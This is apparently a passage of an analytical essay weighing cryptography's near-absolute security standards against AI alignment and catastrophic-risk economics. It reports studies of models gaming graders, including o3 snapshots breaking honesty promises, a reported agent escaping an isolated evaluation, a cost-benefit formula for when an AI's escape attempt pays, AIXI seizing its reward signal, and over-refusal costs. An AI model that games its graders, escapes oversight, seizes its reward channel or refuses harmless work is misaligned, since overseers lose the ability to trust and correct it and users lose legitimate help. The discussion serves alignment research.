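The migration to quantum-resistant algorithms was already under way. A large quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic curves, so NIST ran an open competition for replacements and published the first standards in 2024, though nobody knows when such a computer will exist. An executive order in 2026 moved the deadline for US federal agencies from 2035 to 2030. New equipment for national security systems must use the new algorithms from January 1, 2027. Britain wants organizations with valuable data or critical systems to finish their most important work by 2031. Google has set itself a deadline of 2029, and Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems in the first half of 2027.

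These dates show how hard it is to replace cryptography once it is widely used. Hurst draws a comparison with an earlier federal effort to sign internet address records, which had a deadline of December 2009. Nearly 17 years later, NIST still finds federal domains without signatures. It is therefore much easier to include extra strength at the start than to add it after someone discovers a weakness.

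The new standards have had less testing than the old ones, and Schneier's first reaction was that they might be easier for AI to attack. One answer is to combine an old method with a new one in a hybrid, so that an attacker has to break both. Hybrids need a little more computing and add some complexity, which the NSA had previously given as a reason to avoid them. The NSA now accepts a common hybrid that pairs ML-KEM with an elliptic curve.

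### Did the wide margins prove their worth?

The discoveries of 2026 support keeping wide margins against attacks that improve step by step. AES had three rounds to spare, and the larger versions of HAWK remained impractical to attack even though the expected number of steps needed to break the smallest fell from 2^64 to 2^38. If Valsorda is right, P-384's wide margin has also given its users more time.

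Security margins help much less when somebody finds a flaw in the underlying structure, as happened with SIKE. In addition to high security levels, CIRG therefore recommends hybrids built on different mathematics, systems whose ciphers are easy to replace, and a wider choice of standards, even if some are less efficient.

Overreaction also does harm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged in the week of the warnings, although officials had stressed that there was no immediate and widespread threat.

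### When near-absolute standards pay

Near-absolute standards can pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. Suppose that extra rounds in a cipher cost each of five billion people one cent a year in computing, or $50 million in total, and that a break would cost each person $100, or $500 billion in total. The rounds pay for themselves if they reduce the yearly chance of a break by more than 1 in 10,000. Nobody can measure such a small change, but the threshold is low enough that a careful person could reasonably pay for the extra rounds.

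The same test suggests when such standards make sense outside cryptography:

- **The cost per person is tiny.** Machines should bear most of it, because people's attention runs out.
- **A failure would hit many people together.** Insurance and spare copies help less when everyone depends on the same design.
- **Attackers can reuse a break cheaply, or would pay almost anything for one.** Otherwise the need for profit limits them.
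- **Nobody would notice or be able to undo the harm.** Where failures are visible and repairable, a defender can start with less protection and learn from experience.
- **Designers can state exactly what the component must do.** A precise definition lets experts search for attacks and lets a proof cover a whole class of them.

A component doesn't need to meet all five conditions. A very cheap margin may be worth having even if a failure would be easy to repair, and a costly one may be worthwhile if the harm would be permanent. But without the last condition, a clear definition of success, designers cannot tell how much margin they have bought.

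The signing keys for software updates meet most of the conditions, since one stolen key could put malicious code on millions of devices and a company can guard it without troubling its customers. A rule that makes every employee change a password each quarter fits them poorly, because it burdens the whole staff and a break in one account doesn't open the others. A perfect cipher wouldn't have helped the bank that printed its test code in a branch manual, because the cash machine would still have paid out when someone entered the code.

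## Do the critiques apply to AI alignment?

AI alignment means making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Some alignment researchers want to hold AI to standards as strict as those for ciphers. The best known of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), borrowed the security mindset from Schneier and argued that anyone who builds a machine smarter than people needs it.

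### The case for the security mindset

Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (MIRI, 2017) is a fictional dialogue in which Coral, a security professional, imagines a program that accepts one kilobyte of input. The program has about 10^2,400 possible inputs, and 10^100 of them make it misbehave. Random inputs would not hit one of these before the end of the universe, but an intelligent attacker who understands the program might find one. Coral adds that the search matters more than the attacker's hostility, because anything that searches hard for particular outcomes can push a system into states its designer never imagined. Yudkowsky expects a powerful AI to search very hard.

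Coral calls imagining attacks and blocking each one "ordinary paranoia." People with the full security mindset also try to make fewer assumptions. For example, an ordinary paranoid hides the password file, encrypts it, and then hides the key, while someone with the full mindset stores only hashes, so the system stays safe even if a thief reads the file.

Yudkowsky applied this to an AI that might improve itself overnight while nobody was watching. When told that such rapid improvement was unlikely, he answered that designers should not have to guess. They could make the system stop after a set amount of improvement and wait for a programmer to check it, which would work no matter how fast it improved. He also held that nobody should run a search that would hurt them if it succeeded, however sure they are that it will fail.

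*AI safety mindset*, an article on the alignment reference site Arbital, compares designing AI to designing NASA's space probes. NASA's engineers would fix software that would crash when seven planets lined up, even if the planets would never line up during the mission, because the possibility of a crash shows that the design is faulty. The equivalent test for an AI is whether it would hurt people if it knew everything and could do anything.

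These arguments defend absolutism only in some settings. Arbital concedes that fixing every exotic bug may be a poor use of money for a word processor. In Yudkowsky's second dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Coral accepts that when software can't destroy anything important, its makers should probably fix bugs as they appear. Herley accepts the traditional model in high-assurance settings, so the disagreement is largely about whether AI is one of them.

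In *Security Mindset*, a security tester with more than 20 years' experience argues that people should expect total annihilation from a misaligned superintelligence unless they have reason to think otherwise. The tester describes a client whose website let attackers insert their own code through its forms. Every year the client wrote a filter for the latest attack in the tester's report, and the tester found a way around it. Software companies needed many such failures to learn what a proper fix looked like, and AI developers may not get many chances. The history of software supports the claim that designers miss flaws, but not the prediction of annihilation, since attackers never use most of those flaws.

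### Is there an adversary?

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 5 percent, thinks comparing alignment to security is misleading. A defense that blocks 99 percent of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers switch to the ones it misses. But training is a mathematical procedure that adjusts a model's weights to improve its score, and it does not search for ways around a researcher's precautions. Pope therefore thinks a method that gives an AI good values 99 percent of the time is very close to a full solution.

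Pope accepts that users attack finished models, for instance with prompts that get around their restrictions, but he argues that a model does not normally try to break its own rules. People would behave badly too under enough pain or hunger, and decent people try to avoid such situations. An AI could likewise learn to avoid inputs that would corrupt it. He adds that a security mindset would be a terrible way to raise children, the one case in which people already shape the values of an intelligent being.

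One reader replied that the adversary could be the AI itself. The reader argued that training searches through possible programs for one that scores well, and that the program it finds may oppose its makers, so developers need the security mindset when they choose what to reward. Pope agreed that a misaligned AI would be "thinking back" and that the security mindset would then be appropriate, but he denied that this made the training procedure an adversary. They still disagreed about how often training would produce such a system. The reader thought most choices of reward and data would miss the narrow target of an aligned AI, while Pope thought researchers had made enormous progress, mostly by starting with models that had already learned from large amounts of text how to interpret limited instructions.

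Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, makes the same distinction in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*. Suppose that 1 percent of the models a training method might produce are hostile. Reducing that to 0.1 percent cuts the developer's risk tenfold. But if the developer already has a hostile model that could escape in 100 ways, blocking 99 of them achieves very little. The developer is then in the same position as Alice in the binary model, who gains nothing from partial effort.

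### Other reasons to plan for the worst

Shlegeris thinks that people confuse several reasons for assuming the worst, and only some of them imply that the worst is likely.

| Reason | Does it mean things will probably go badly? | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Something is working against you. | Yes | Evidence that nothing is, or that it could not find a harmful action |
| Most of the possible outcomes are bad. | Yes | Evidence that good outcomes are more common |
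| A solution to the hardest case also works in easier ones. | No | Evidence that the hardest case has no solution |
| Your work matters most if the problem is harder than you expect. | No | A belief that disaster is already more likely than not |
| Many unlikely failures could each cause disaster. | Only if there are enough of them | Evidence that there are few, or that each is extremely rare |

Cryptographers often assume that someone is reading every message, because a method that works under that assumption also works when nobody is reading them. An alignment researcher can make a similarly pessimistic assumption without believing it is true.

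The last reason depends on how likely each failure is. If there are 100 independent ways to fail and each has a 1 percent chance, the chance of at least one failure is about 63 percent. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance, it is about 1 percent.

The fourth reason comes from how the benefit of effort depends on the initial chance of success. In the second dialogue, Coral is asked to advise a careless company, and she puts the odds against it building a secure product at a million to one. If her advice made the odds five times better, they would still be 200,000 to one against. The same improvement would raise a 15 percent chance of success to about 47 percent. Coral therefore refuses to help, much as the binary model would suggest. But her refusal depends on her estimate of the odds, and somebody who thinks the company has a 15 percent chance should help.

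### Does training produce systems that work against their tests?

Pope's argument depends on developers being able to tell when training has worked. Many models learn partly through reinforcement learning, in which a grader, often an automated program, scores their attempts. Training then makes high-scoring behavior more common. A reward-seeking model works out what the grader will reward and does that, even if its developers wanted something else.

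*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. An AI that learned to spin a boat in circles in a racing game was hacking its reward without any concept of a grader. A model that considers rigging a software test, but decides against it because the grader would probably notice, is reward-seeking even though it hasn't hacked anything. Its behavior looks the same as that of a model that never considered cheating.

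*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a test to tell such models apart. The researchers, from the AI safety organization Apollo Research and from OpenAI, made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, graders preferred a certain coding style and developers preferred the opposite, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. A model that cares about the grader should change its style to match the grader's supposed preference. The researchers did not state the preference in a prompt, because a model might recognize that as a test.

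To check the method, they trained models to please a grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and the method correctly identified whom each was trained to please. They then tested snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later snapshots sided with the grader more than earlier ones did.

In another test, the model could complete a task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. A late snapshot broke the promise 87 percent of the time after reading documents that said graders rewarded finishing the task, and 9 percent of the time after reading that they rewarded honesty. For an earlier snapshot, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The late snapshot's rate was almost as high as 87 percent before it read any documents, so the documents mainly made it honest when it believed that graders rewarded honesty.

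The snapshots were not the released version of o3, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the situations they tested. They also cite evidence from another company, Anthropic. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of being graded in about 5 percent of sampled episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

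*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the o3 finding on Olmo 3, an open model. It compared versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, and found no such effect. This was a project for a training course, and Olmo may have had much less reinforcement learning than o3, but the result is a good reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always makes models reward-seeking.

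*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simulation in which a trait that the reward ignored became more common because it tended to accompany behavior that the reward favored. As a simplified example of how quickly this can happen, suppose a model considers what the grader wants in 10 percent of its answers, and those answers earn an average score of 0.6 while the others earn 0.5. If each round of training makes answers more common in proportion to their scores, the trait will appear in about 81 percent of answers after 20 rounds.

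Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that spread traits during training, so that developers can find and address the ones that make misaligned traits more common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when reward-seeking should emerge, and suggests that more varied training makes it more likely. Even if reward-seeking is very rare at first, enough variety can make it dominate. One plausible reason is that a trick for a single task helps only on that task, while working out what the grader rewards helps on all of them. This creates a problem for developers, because varied training is also the usual way to stop a model from relying on the wrong clues.

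Other evidence supports Pope's optimism. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced all ten and largely preserved the model's general ability. They also worked on larger models and on tests the agents had not trained against, and they outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who each had up to eight hours.

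The two sets of results are compatible. Training can reduce failures that developers know how to measure, but a reward-seeking model could pass the same tests by detecting what they reward. Pope is right that the training procedure has no hostile intentions, but a method that seems to work 99 percent of the time in tests may work much less often when nobody is grading. The o3 results show a model doing what the grader rewards instead of what its developers want, which is far from secretly planning to harm them.

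### What would an attack cost an AI?

Herley argues that there are too few persistent attackers for everyone to face one. This should not reassure AI developers much, because a misaligned model would already be inside the company, and every copy might share its aims.

His profit condition is harder to apply. A model doesn't pay for its own computing, so an attempt to escape or cheat may cost it almost nothing in money. It may still have something to lose, since developers who catch it can retrain it or shut it down. If it gains G by succeeding and loses L by being caught, trying is worthwhile only if the chance of success is more than

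L ÷ (G + L).

A model that would gain nine times what it could lose needs a chance of success above 10 percent to expect a net gain. If the gain is 999 times the loss, the threshold falls to 0.1 percent. If the possible gain has no limit, any nonzero chance is enough, which is one of the two cases in which Herley says the binary model applies.

How much a model stands to gain depends on its goal. The gain is small if the goal is a good score on its current task, and Meinke's example of the model that decided not to rig a test suggests that the risk of being caught can deter such a model. But Arbital describes a theoretical design called AIXI, which would seek the highest possible reward for as long as it ran. A student, Nick Hay, pointed out that AIXI would do better by seizing control of the reward signal than by obeying its programmers, and that gain could be worth almost any risk.

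Fear of punishment also stops working when no one can catch the AI or it becomes strong enough to resist. Defenders then face something like the binary model. Arbital treats security against a superintelligence as unobtainable and advises people never to create such an opponent, rather than try to block every attack. Herley would presumably agree that nobody can block every attack, but the alignment researchers conclude from this that the AI must not want to attack in the first place.

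### Should a danger need a demonstration?

Hackers say "POC or GTFO," meaning show a proof of concept (a working attack) or go away. In *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism*, the blogger lc recommends a similar rule for alignment. Security researchers who list many possible disasters get credit for the few that happen, while people forget the rest. Many attacks that sound plausible fail because of small details. lc calls worrying about such attacks "seeing ghosts," after chess players who imagine threats that are not on the board.

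lc illustrates this with an invented story about a 1980s network program. A security researcher warns its developer that an overlong message could overwrite the computer's memory, a flaw the researcher once heard somebody describe at a party. Neither understands the attack properly, so they agree on a defense against a version that would not work. In a second telling, the developer demands a demonstration. The researcher spends eight weeks on it, discovers that the first idea was wrong and returns with a working attack, and they choose a more useful defense. Even that fails against a cleverer attacker later, but they have learned something true about the problem.

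A commenter on the post objected that the rule can't apply literally to future technology, since nobody should want a working example of a misaligned superintelligence. Cryptography also provides a counterexample, because cryptographers held a conference in 2006 on ciphers that could resist quantum computers, when the most a quantum computer had done was factor 15. They had good reason to worry without a demonstration, because a published algorithm already showed exactly how a large enough quantum computer would break the old ciphers. Arguments about misaligned AI are much less precise. As a compromise, the commenter suggested that people without a demonstration should admit they are unsure.

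Herley's complaint about unfalsifiable claims also applies to AI alignment. If a company reviews every model for months before releasing it and nothing goes wrong, nobody can tell whether the reviews were necessary. If a model behaves well in every test, a pessimist can say it is hiding its real aims. Højmark and colleagues show how to make part of this claim testable. They predicted that a reward-seeking model would change its behavior when its beliefs about the grader changed, and the Olmo result shows that such a test can contradict the prediction. These tests cannot check claims about machines far more capable than today's, whether the claims are alarming or reassuring.

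### What does caution cost?

In the second dialogue, Coral estimates that making a new kind of system secure adds at least two years or 50 percent to its development time, whichever is less. She also says that OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, can't do a tenth of what the more popular Ubuntu does. Both figures are rough judgments. A careful AI company that accepted the delay and the missing features might lose the market to a careless rival.

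Users also lose out if caution makes a model refuse harmless requests. If people send an assistant a billion requests a day, and it wrongly refuses one in 1,000, wasting a minute each time, users lose about 6.1 million hours a year. At $10 an hour, the caution would have to prevent about $61 million of harm a year to be worthwhile. It might do so by stopping a few serious crimes, but not if the criminals could easily find the same information elsewhere.

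Herley's objection is much weaker against precautions that users never notice. Chen and colleagues reduced ten failures with little loss of ability, and developers pay for testing a model before release. These precautions are better judged by what else the researchers could have done with their time. A commenter on Arbital argued that alignment researchers are choosing between different ways to fail, not between extra work and failure. One proposal might have a subtle flaw that only a brilliant adversary could exploit, while another might make AI 100 times as expensive to run, so that nobody would use it. The commenter wanted to fix the obvious problems first.

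### Is there any breach data?

Alignment has no dataset comparable to Verizon's collection of 22,000 breaches. Developers and outside testers publish results for particular models. For example, the evaluation organization METR recorded its highest detected rate of cheating for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Such results show that cheating occurs in tests, but not how often it harms anyone. There are fewer incidents outside tests, though *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke out of a supposedly isolated evaluation and compromised another company's systems.

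Even a complete list of known incidents would have the same gap as the data on espionage, because it would leave out any model that successfully hid its actions. It would also provide little evidence about systems more capable than those on the list. People defending against phishing can assume that next year's criminals will want money and use mostly familiar methods, but AI developers can't assume that next year's model will fail in the same ways as this year's.

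Developers may also have weak incentives to collect such data. *Security Mindset* notes that the retailer TJX suffered one of the largest data breaches in history, yet its share price soon recovered because customers bore much of the cost. If an AI company's mistakes mostly harm other people, its own losses will also understate the danger.

### Is an AI system more like a cipher or an office network?

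An AI model meets several of the conditions under which cryptographers' strict standards make sense. Millions of people use copies of the same model, so one flaw can affect them all. A prompt that gets around its restrictions can work for anyone who reuses it. Harm may also go unnoticed, for instance if a model writes insecure code.

Nobody can say exactly what an aligned model must do. A cipher has a precise job, so experts can spend years attacking it and measure how close they have come to breaking it. Developers have no comparable way to measure how far a model is from a serious failure, and they replace models far more often than cryptographers replace ciphers. In these respects a model resembles an office network, a large, changing system whose defenders rely on finding and fixing problems.

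Arbital recommends making alignment more like cryptography by using simple designs that people can describe mathematically. Its example of needless complexity is the German Enigma machine. The designers added a part that scrambled each letter three more times, but this also meant that no letter could ever encrypt to itself, which helped the Allies break the code. AIXI, by contrast, was useful because its definition was so exact that once Hay found the flaw, nobody could reply that the designer had meant something else.

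Some of the rules around today's models can be simple, even though the models are not. A rule such as "Stop after this much improvement and wait for approval" is precise enough to attack and test, and it takes little of users' time. A developer could reasonably hold such a rule to a cryptographer's standard while repeatedly testing and repairing the model's general behavior, much as one would an office network.

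The commenter on Arbital suggested that the whole field work in a similar order, first looking for methods that might work at all and becoming stricter once researchers understood which ones were practical. The commenter guessed that this approach would have suited the early days of cryptography. Early cryptographers could replace a broken cipher, although they could not make the messages it had exposed secret again. The suggestion is therefore most convincing for AI systems whose failures people can still detect and repair.

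## Can costs and benefits be weighed when a failure is catastrophic and irreversible?

People recover from most security failures, and defenders learn from them. Some AI researchers fear a failure after which nobody could recover or learn. Expected loss is a much poorer guide to that kind of failure, though economists and engineers have found ways to keep using it.

### What an average leaves out

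An expected loss is an average, so it is most useful to someone who will face the same risk many times or who shares it with many others, as an insurer's clients do. Someone who faces it alone can make up for a disaster in other years only if they survive it. Estimating the average also depends on records of past losses, which don't exist for a disaster that has never happened.

Suppose an investment has a 1 percent chance each year of becoming worthless and otherwise grows by 5 percent. Its average growth is almost 4 percent a year, and after 50 years investors have, on average, about seven times the original sum. But 39 percent of them have lost everything, and the average is high only because the rest have more than eleven times what they started with. After 200 years, 13 percent have anything left. Someone who spreads money over a thousand such investments will do well, but humanity has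 no similar way to spread a risk to its own survival.

The 39 percent comes from a general formula. If the yearly risk is p, then over n years

chance of at least one disaster = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

To keep the total risk of disaster below 1 percent over 50 years, the yearly risk has to stay below about 1 in 5,000. If the yearly risk starts at 1 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the total never exceeds about 9.5 percent, but if it stays at 1 percent, disaster is eventually almost certain.

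Irreversible harm also makes waiting more valuable. A company that delays a product can still release it if the danger turns out to be small, but it can't undo a catastrophe caused by releasing too early. But delay can also do permanent harm, because people the product would have saved may die in the meantime.

### The dismal theorem

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that rare disasters can take over a cost-benefit calculation entirely. Weitzman (2008), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, started from 22 studies of how much the Earth would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Taken together, they implied roughly a 5 percent chance of more than 7°C and a 1 percent chance of more than 10°C. Warming also releases greenhouse gases from thawing soils, which causes more warming. The standard formula is

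warming = 1.2 ÷ (1 − g),

where g is the strength of such feedbacks. For 7°C, g is about 0.83. Adding 0.067 for the thawing soils raises the warming to 11.5°C. The same small addition turns 10°C into 22.6°C, so a modest uncertainty about g becomes an enormous one about the worst outcomes. Weitzman called his figures "wildly-uncertain unbelievably-crude ballpark estimates," and thought that this crudeness was a large part of the problem.

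Weitzman's "dismal theorem" rests on two main assumptions. The first is that people must estimate the spread of possible outcomes from limited data. With a bell curve of known spread, extreme events are very rare. Uncertainty about the spread gives the forecast a heavy tail (Weitzman calls it "fat"), which makes extremes much more likely. The second assumption is that each further loss hurts more as people get poorer, without limit, so that losing everything is infinitely bad. Together, these assumptions can make the expected loss infinite, and then any sum is worth paying for a little more safety.

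Weitzman didn't think society should pay an unlimited amount, so he put a very large but limited value on the survival of civilization, much as governments put a value on preventing a death. The amount society should pay is then finite, but it depends heavily on the value chosen. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details.

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who also studied climate policy, thought the theorem applied to far fewer cases than its author implied. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, reduced it to two numbers. The first, α, measures how steeply losses hurt more as people get poorer. The second, k, measures how quickly extreme poverty becomes improbable, so a small k means a heavier tail. The expected loss is finite only if

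k + 2 > α.

A heavy tail is not enough by itself to produce an infinite expected loss. In one of his examples, α is 2.5 and k is 1.5. Each further halving of people's consumption adds half as much to the expected loss as the halving before it, so the total stays finite. In another, α is 3.5 and k is 1. Each halving adds about 1.4 times as much as the last, so the total grows without limit.

Nordhaus also rejected the idea that anything could be infinitely bad. Under Weitzman's assumption, society should pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the chance of impact were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Real societies accept tiny risks when removing them would be ruinous. He added that the theorem does not include policies. If nothing could stop the very worst asteroids, they would not change how much anyone should spend.

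Nordhaus argued that records of ancient climates set an upper limit on warming, and that the distribution of past economic collapses did not have a heavy enough tail for Weitzman's theorem to apply. He concluded that nobody had yet found a "loaded gun." The climate records are a good reply to Weitzman's particular example, but economic history is weaker evidence about a new technology because it includes only collapses that people survived to record.

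Nordhaus seems right that the loss should be finite, but its size is still open to dispute. If each of eight billion lives is worth $10 million, the asteroid defense is worth buying when the chance of impact exceeds 1 in 8,000. If counting future generations makes the loss a hundred times larger, the threshold drops to 1 in 800,000, and measuring asteroids can't determine how much those generations should count.

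### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Sometimes a scientific analysis finds that the probability of a catastrophe is far below any such threshold. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argued that such an analysis gives only the probability that would hold if its argument were sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A).

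In their example, a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the report is flawed.

Such mistakes are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the top ones. They distinguish errors of theory, modeling and calculation. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2 percent of the time, even though lives are at stake.

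If an argument that puts a risk at one in a billion is flawed, it is more likely to have understated the danger than overstated it, because almost any other value is higher. For a moderate risk, a flawed argument could just as easily overstate the danger, but the correction hardly matters, since it might change 10 percent to 10.001 percent.

The dispute over the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, is an extreme example of this problem. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist put the chance of a disastrous black hole at less than 1 in 10^40. The chance of an error in the physics is much higher than that.

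A second, independent argument can greatly reduce the estimated risk. If each of two arguments has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total risk in the earlier example falls from one in a million to about two in a billion. Physicists had such an argument for the collider, because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and other bodies with at least as much energy for billions of years without destroying them. There is no comparable natural evidence for advanced AI. Several tests of an AI model may also share a weakness, for example if the model can tell it is being tested.

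### Targets for accidents too rare to count

Engineers set numerical targets for how rare disasters should be long before they had enough accidents to count. In probabilistic risk assessment, they divide an accident into steps whose frequency they can estimate. Suppose a reactor's cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and each of two emergency pumps fails to start one time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, all three failures coincide once in 10 million years. But if one pipe break in 1,000 also floods both pumps, they coincide about once in a million years. Much of the skill in these assessments is in finding such shared causes.

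The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims for serious core damage less than once in 10,000 years of operating a reactor. The world's power reactors have run for a total of roughly 20,000 years, and at least five, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, have suffered such damage. That is about once in 4,000 years. Many of the reactors are not American, but the comparison suggests that the method is accurate to within a factor of a few. The three at Fukushima failed together when one tsunami cut off their backup power.

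Aviation regulators want each failure that could destroy an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. They reasoned that serious accidents happened about once in a million hours, that a tenth of them came from faulty systems, and that an airliner had about 100 system failures that could destroy it. A manufacturer can't test a new plane for a billion hours, so it has to show that such a failure would happen only if several independent parts all failed.

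Weighing costs and benefits works only if engineers model the failure correctly. Boeing assumed that pilots of its 737 MAX would quickly counteract a false activation of a new control system, so it did not treat that failure as catastrophic. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. As Ord and colleagues would expect, the danger came from a mistaken assumption behind the calculation. Regulators then grounded the plane and Boeing redesigned the system, but such corrections are possible only when people are still able to respond after a failure.

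### Losses that no insurer would cover

In the 1950s, private insurers would insure an American reactor for only $60 million, much less than a serious accident might cost. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million from the government and limited the industry's liability to the total. Congress later replaced most of the government's share with a pool. If one reactor has an accident, the owners of all the others must contribute, and the pool now exceeds $16 billion.

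The US law that capped liability for nuclear accidents let companies build reactors without anyone having to price the worst case. It also gave the owners a reason to watch one another. But the Japanese government has estimated the cost of Fukushima at well over $100 billion. In the United States, victims or taxpayers would bear most of a loss that size, so the cap made the largest losses an externality.

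Some people want a similar arrangement for AI, with compulsory insurance and a shared pool. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed another way to handle losses too large for any company to pay, in which courts would award extra damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. If an AI system causes $1 million of harm, and one such accident in 10,000 would have cost $1 trillion, the company would pay the $1 million plus the expected uninsurable loss of $100 million. This would give the company a reason to be careful before a disaster happens, but a court would have to estimate the 1-in-10,000 chance.

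*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that AI companies should be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI regulations. Mowshowitz and Amodei both think liability is necessary but insufficient. One reason is that a company can lose no more than it owns. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion. All of that would cover only 15 percent of a $10 trillion disaster, and after the worst disasters there would be no courts to enforce liability.

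### Risk thresholds for AI

Researchers have tried to adapt engineers' methods to AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) describes a procedure in which assessors list a system's hazards, trace how each could harm society, and estimate the likelihood and severity. This makes assumptions visible, but the estimates rest on much weaker evidence than a pump's failure rate, which engineers can measure by starting the pump thousands of times.

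Most rules for AI use another kind of threshold. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, companies that sign agree to set their own limits in advance on the risk they will accept from their most advanced models, and to proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable. This commitment covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

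| Field | Threshold | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power (US) | Core damage less than once in 10,000 reactor-years | Frequency of an accident |
| Aviation | Each catastrophic failure less than once in a billion flight hours | Frequency of an accident |
| EU code for AI | Levels that each company defines | Mainly what a model can do |
| Anthropic's 2026 policy | A model that could compress two years of AI progress into one | What a model can do |

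A capability threshold is easier to apply than a probability, because testers can examine a model before it has harmed anyone. But it does not measure how much risk remains after the safeguards are in place, which a cost-benefit calculation requires.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, the company would have to introduce stricter safeguards, and it would pause if they were not ready. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

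In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its implied commitment to pause unilaterally, though it kept its existing safeguards. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not show that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was inconclusive, and stronger models were available by the time such trials finished. Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic hoped, and some future safeguards, such as RAND's level 5 protection against the most capable states, might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

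The main argument, made in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others with weaker protections went ahead. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

An invented example shows when this would be true. Suppose a careful company has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and each of its four rivals has a 2 percent chance. The combined chance of a catastrophe is 8.7 percent. If the careful company stops and nothing else changes, the combined chance falls to 7.8 percent. If its customers and researchers move to the rivals and raise each rival's risk to 2.5 percent, the combined chance rises to 9.6 percent. If one rival is persuaded to stop as well and the others stay at 2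 percent, it falls to about 5.9 percent. The case for continuing therefore depends on how rivals would respond, which nobody has measured. A company that profits from continuing also has an incentive to expect the worst of them.

Williams and Freund found a weakness in the old policy too. Anthropic had a reason not to declare that it had passed a threshold, because passing one could trigger a very expensive pause. A footnote also allowed it to relax its safeguards if competitors did not have equivalent ones. Williams and Freund concluded that openly dropping the commitment was better than keeping one Anthropic would not follow. But they warned that the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use it as an excuse. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken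 its word.

The new policy still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations. One is when it has a highly capable model and a clear lead. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, in which case Anthropic must match them. Anthropic doesn't promise to wait in the more likely situation of a close race with some careless rivals.

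On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while it "races to build it first," and of quietly weakening its safety pledges. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organizers also cited the loss of the pause commitment. The signers included the president of MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. More than 1,000 people signed within a week. The word "quietly" is unfair to the February change, which Anthropic announced and explained. But there is a real tension between Anthropic's warnings and its race to build the technology, and its answer depends mostly on what it says about its competitors.

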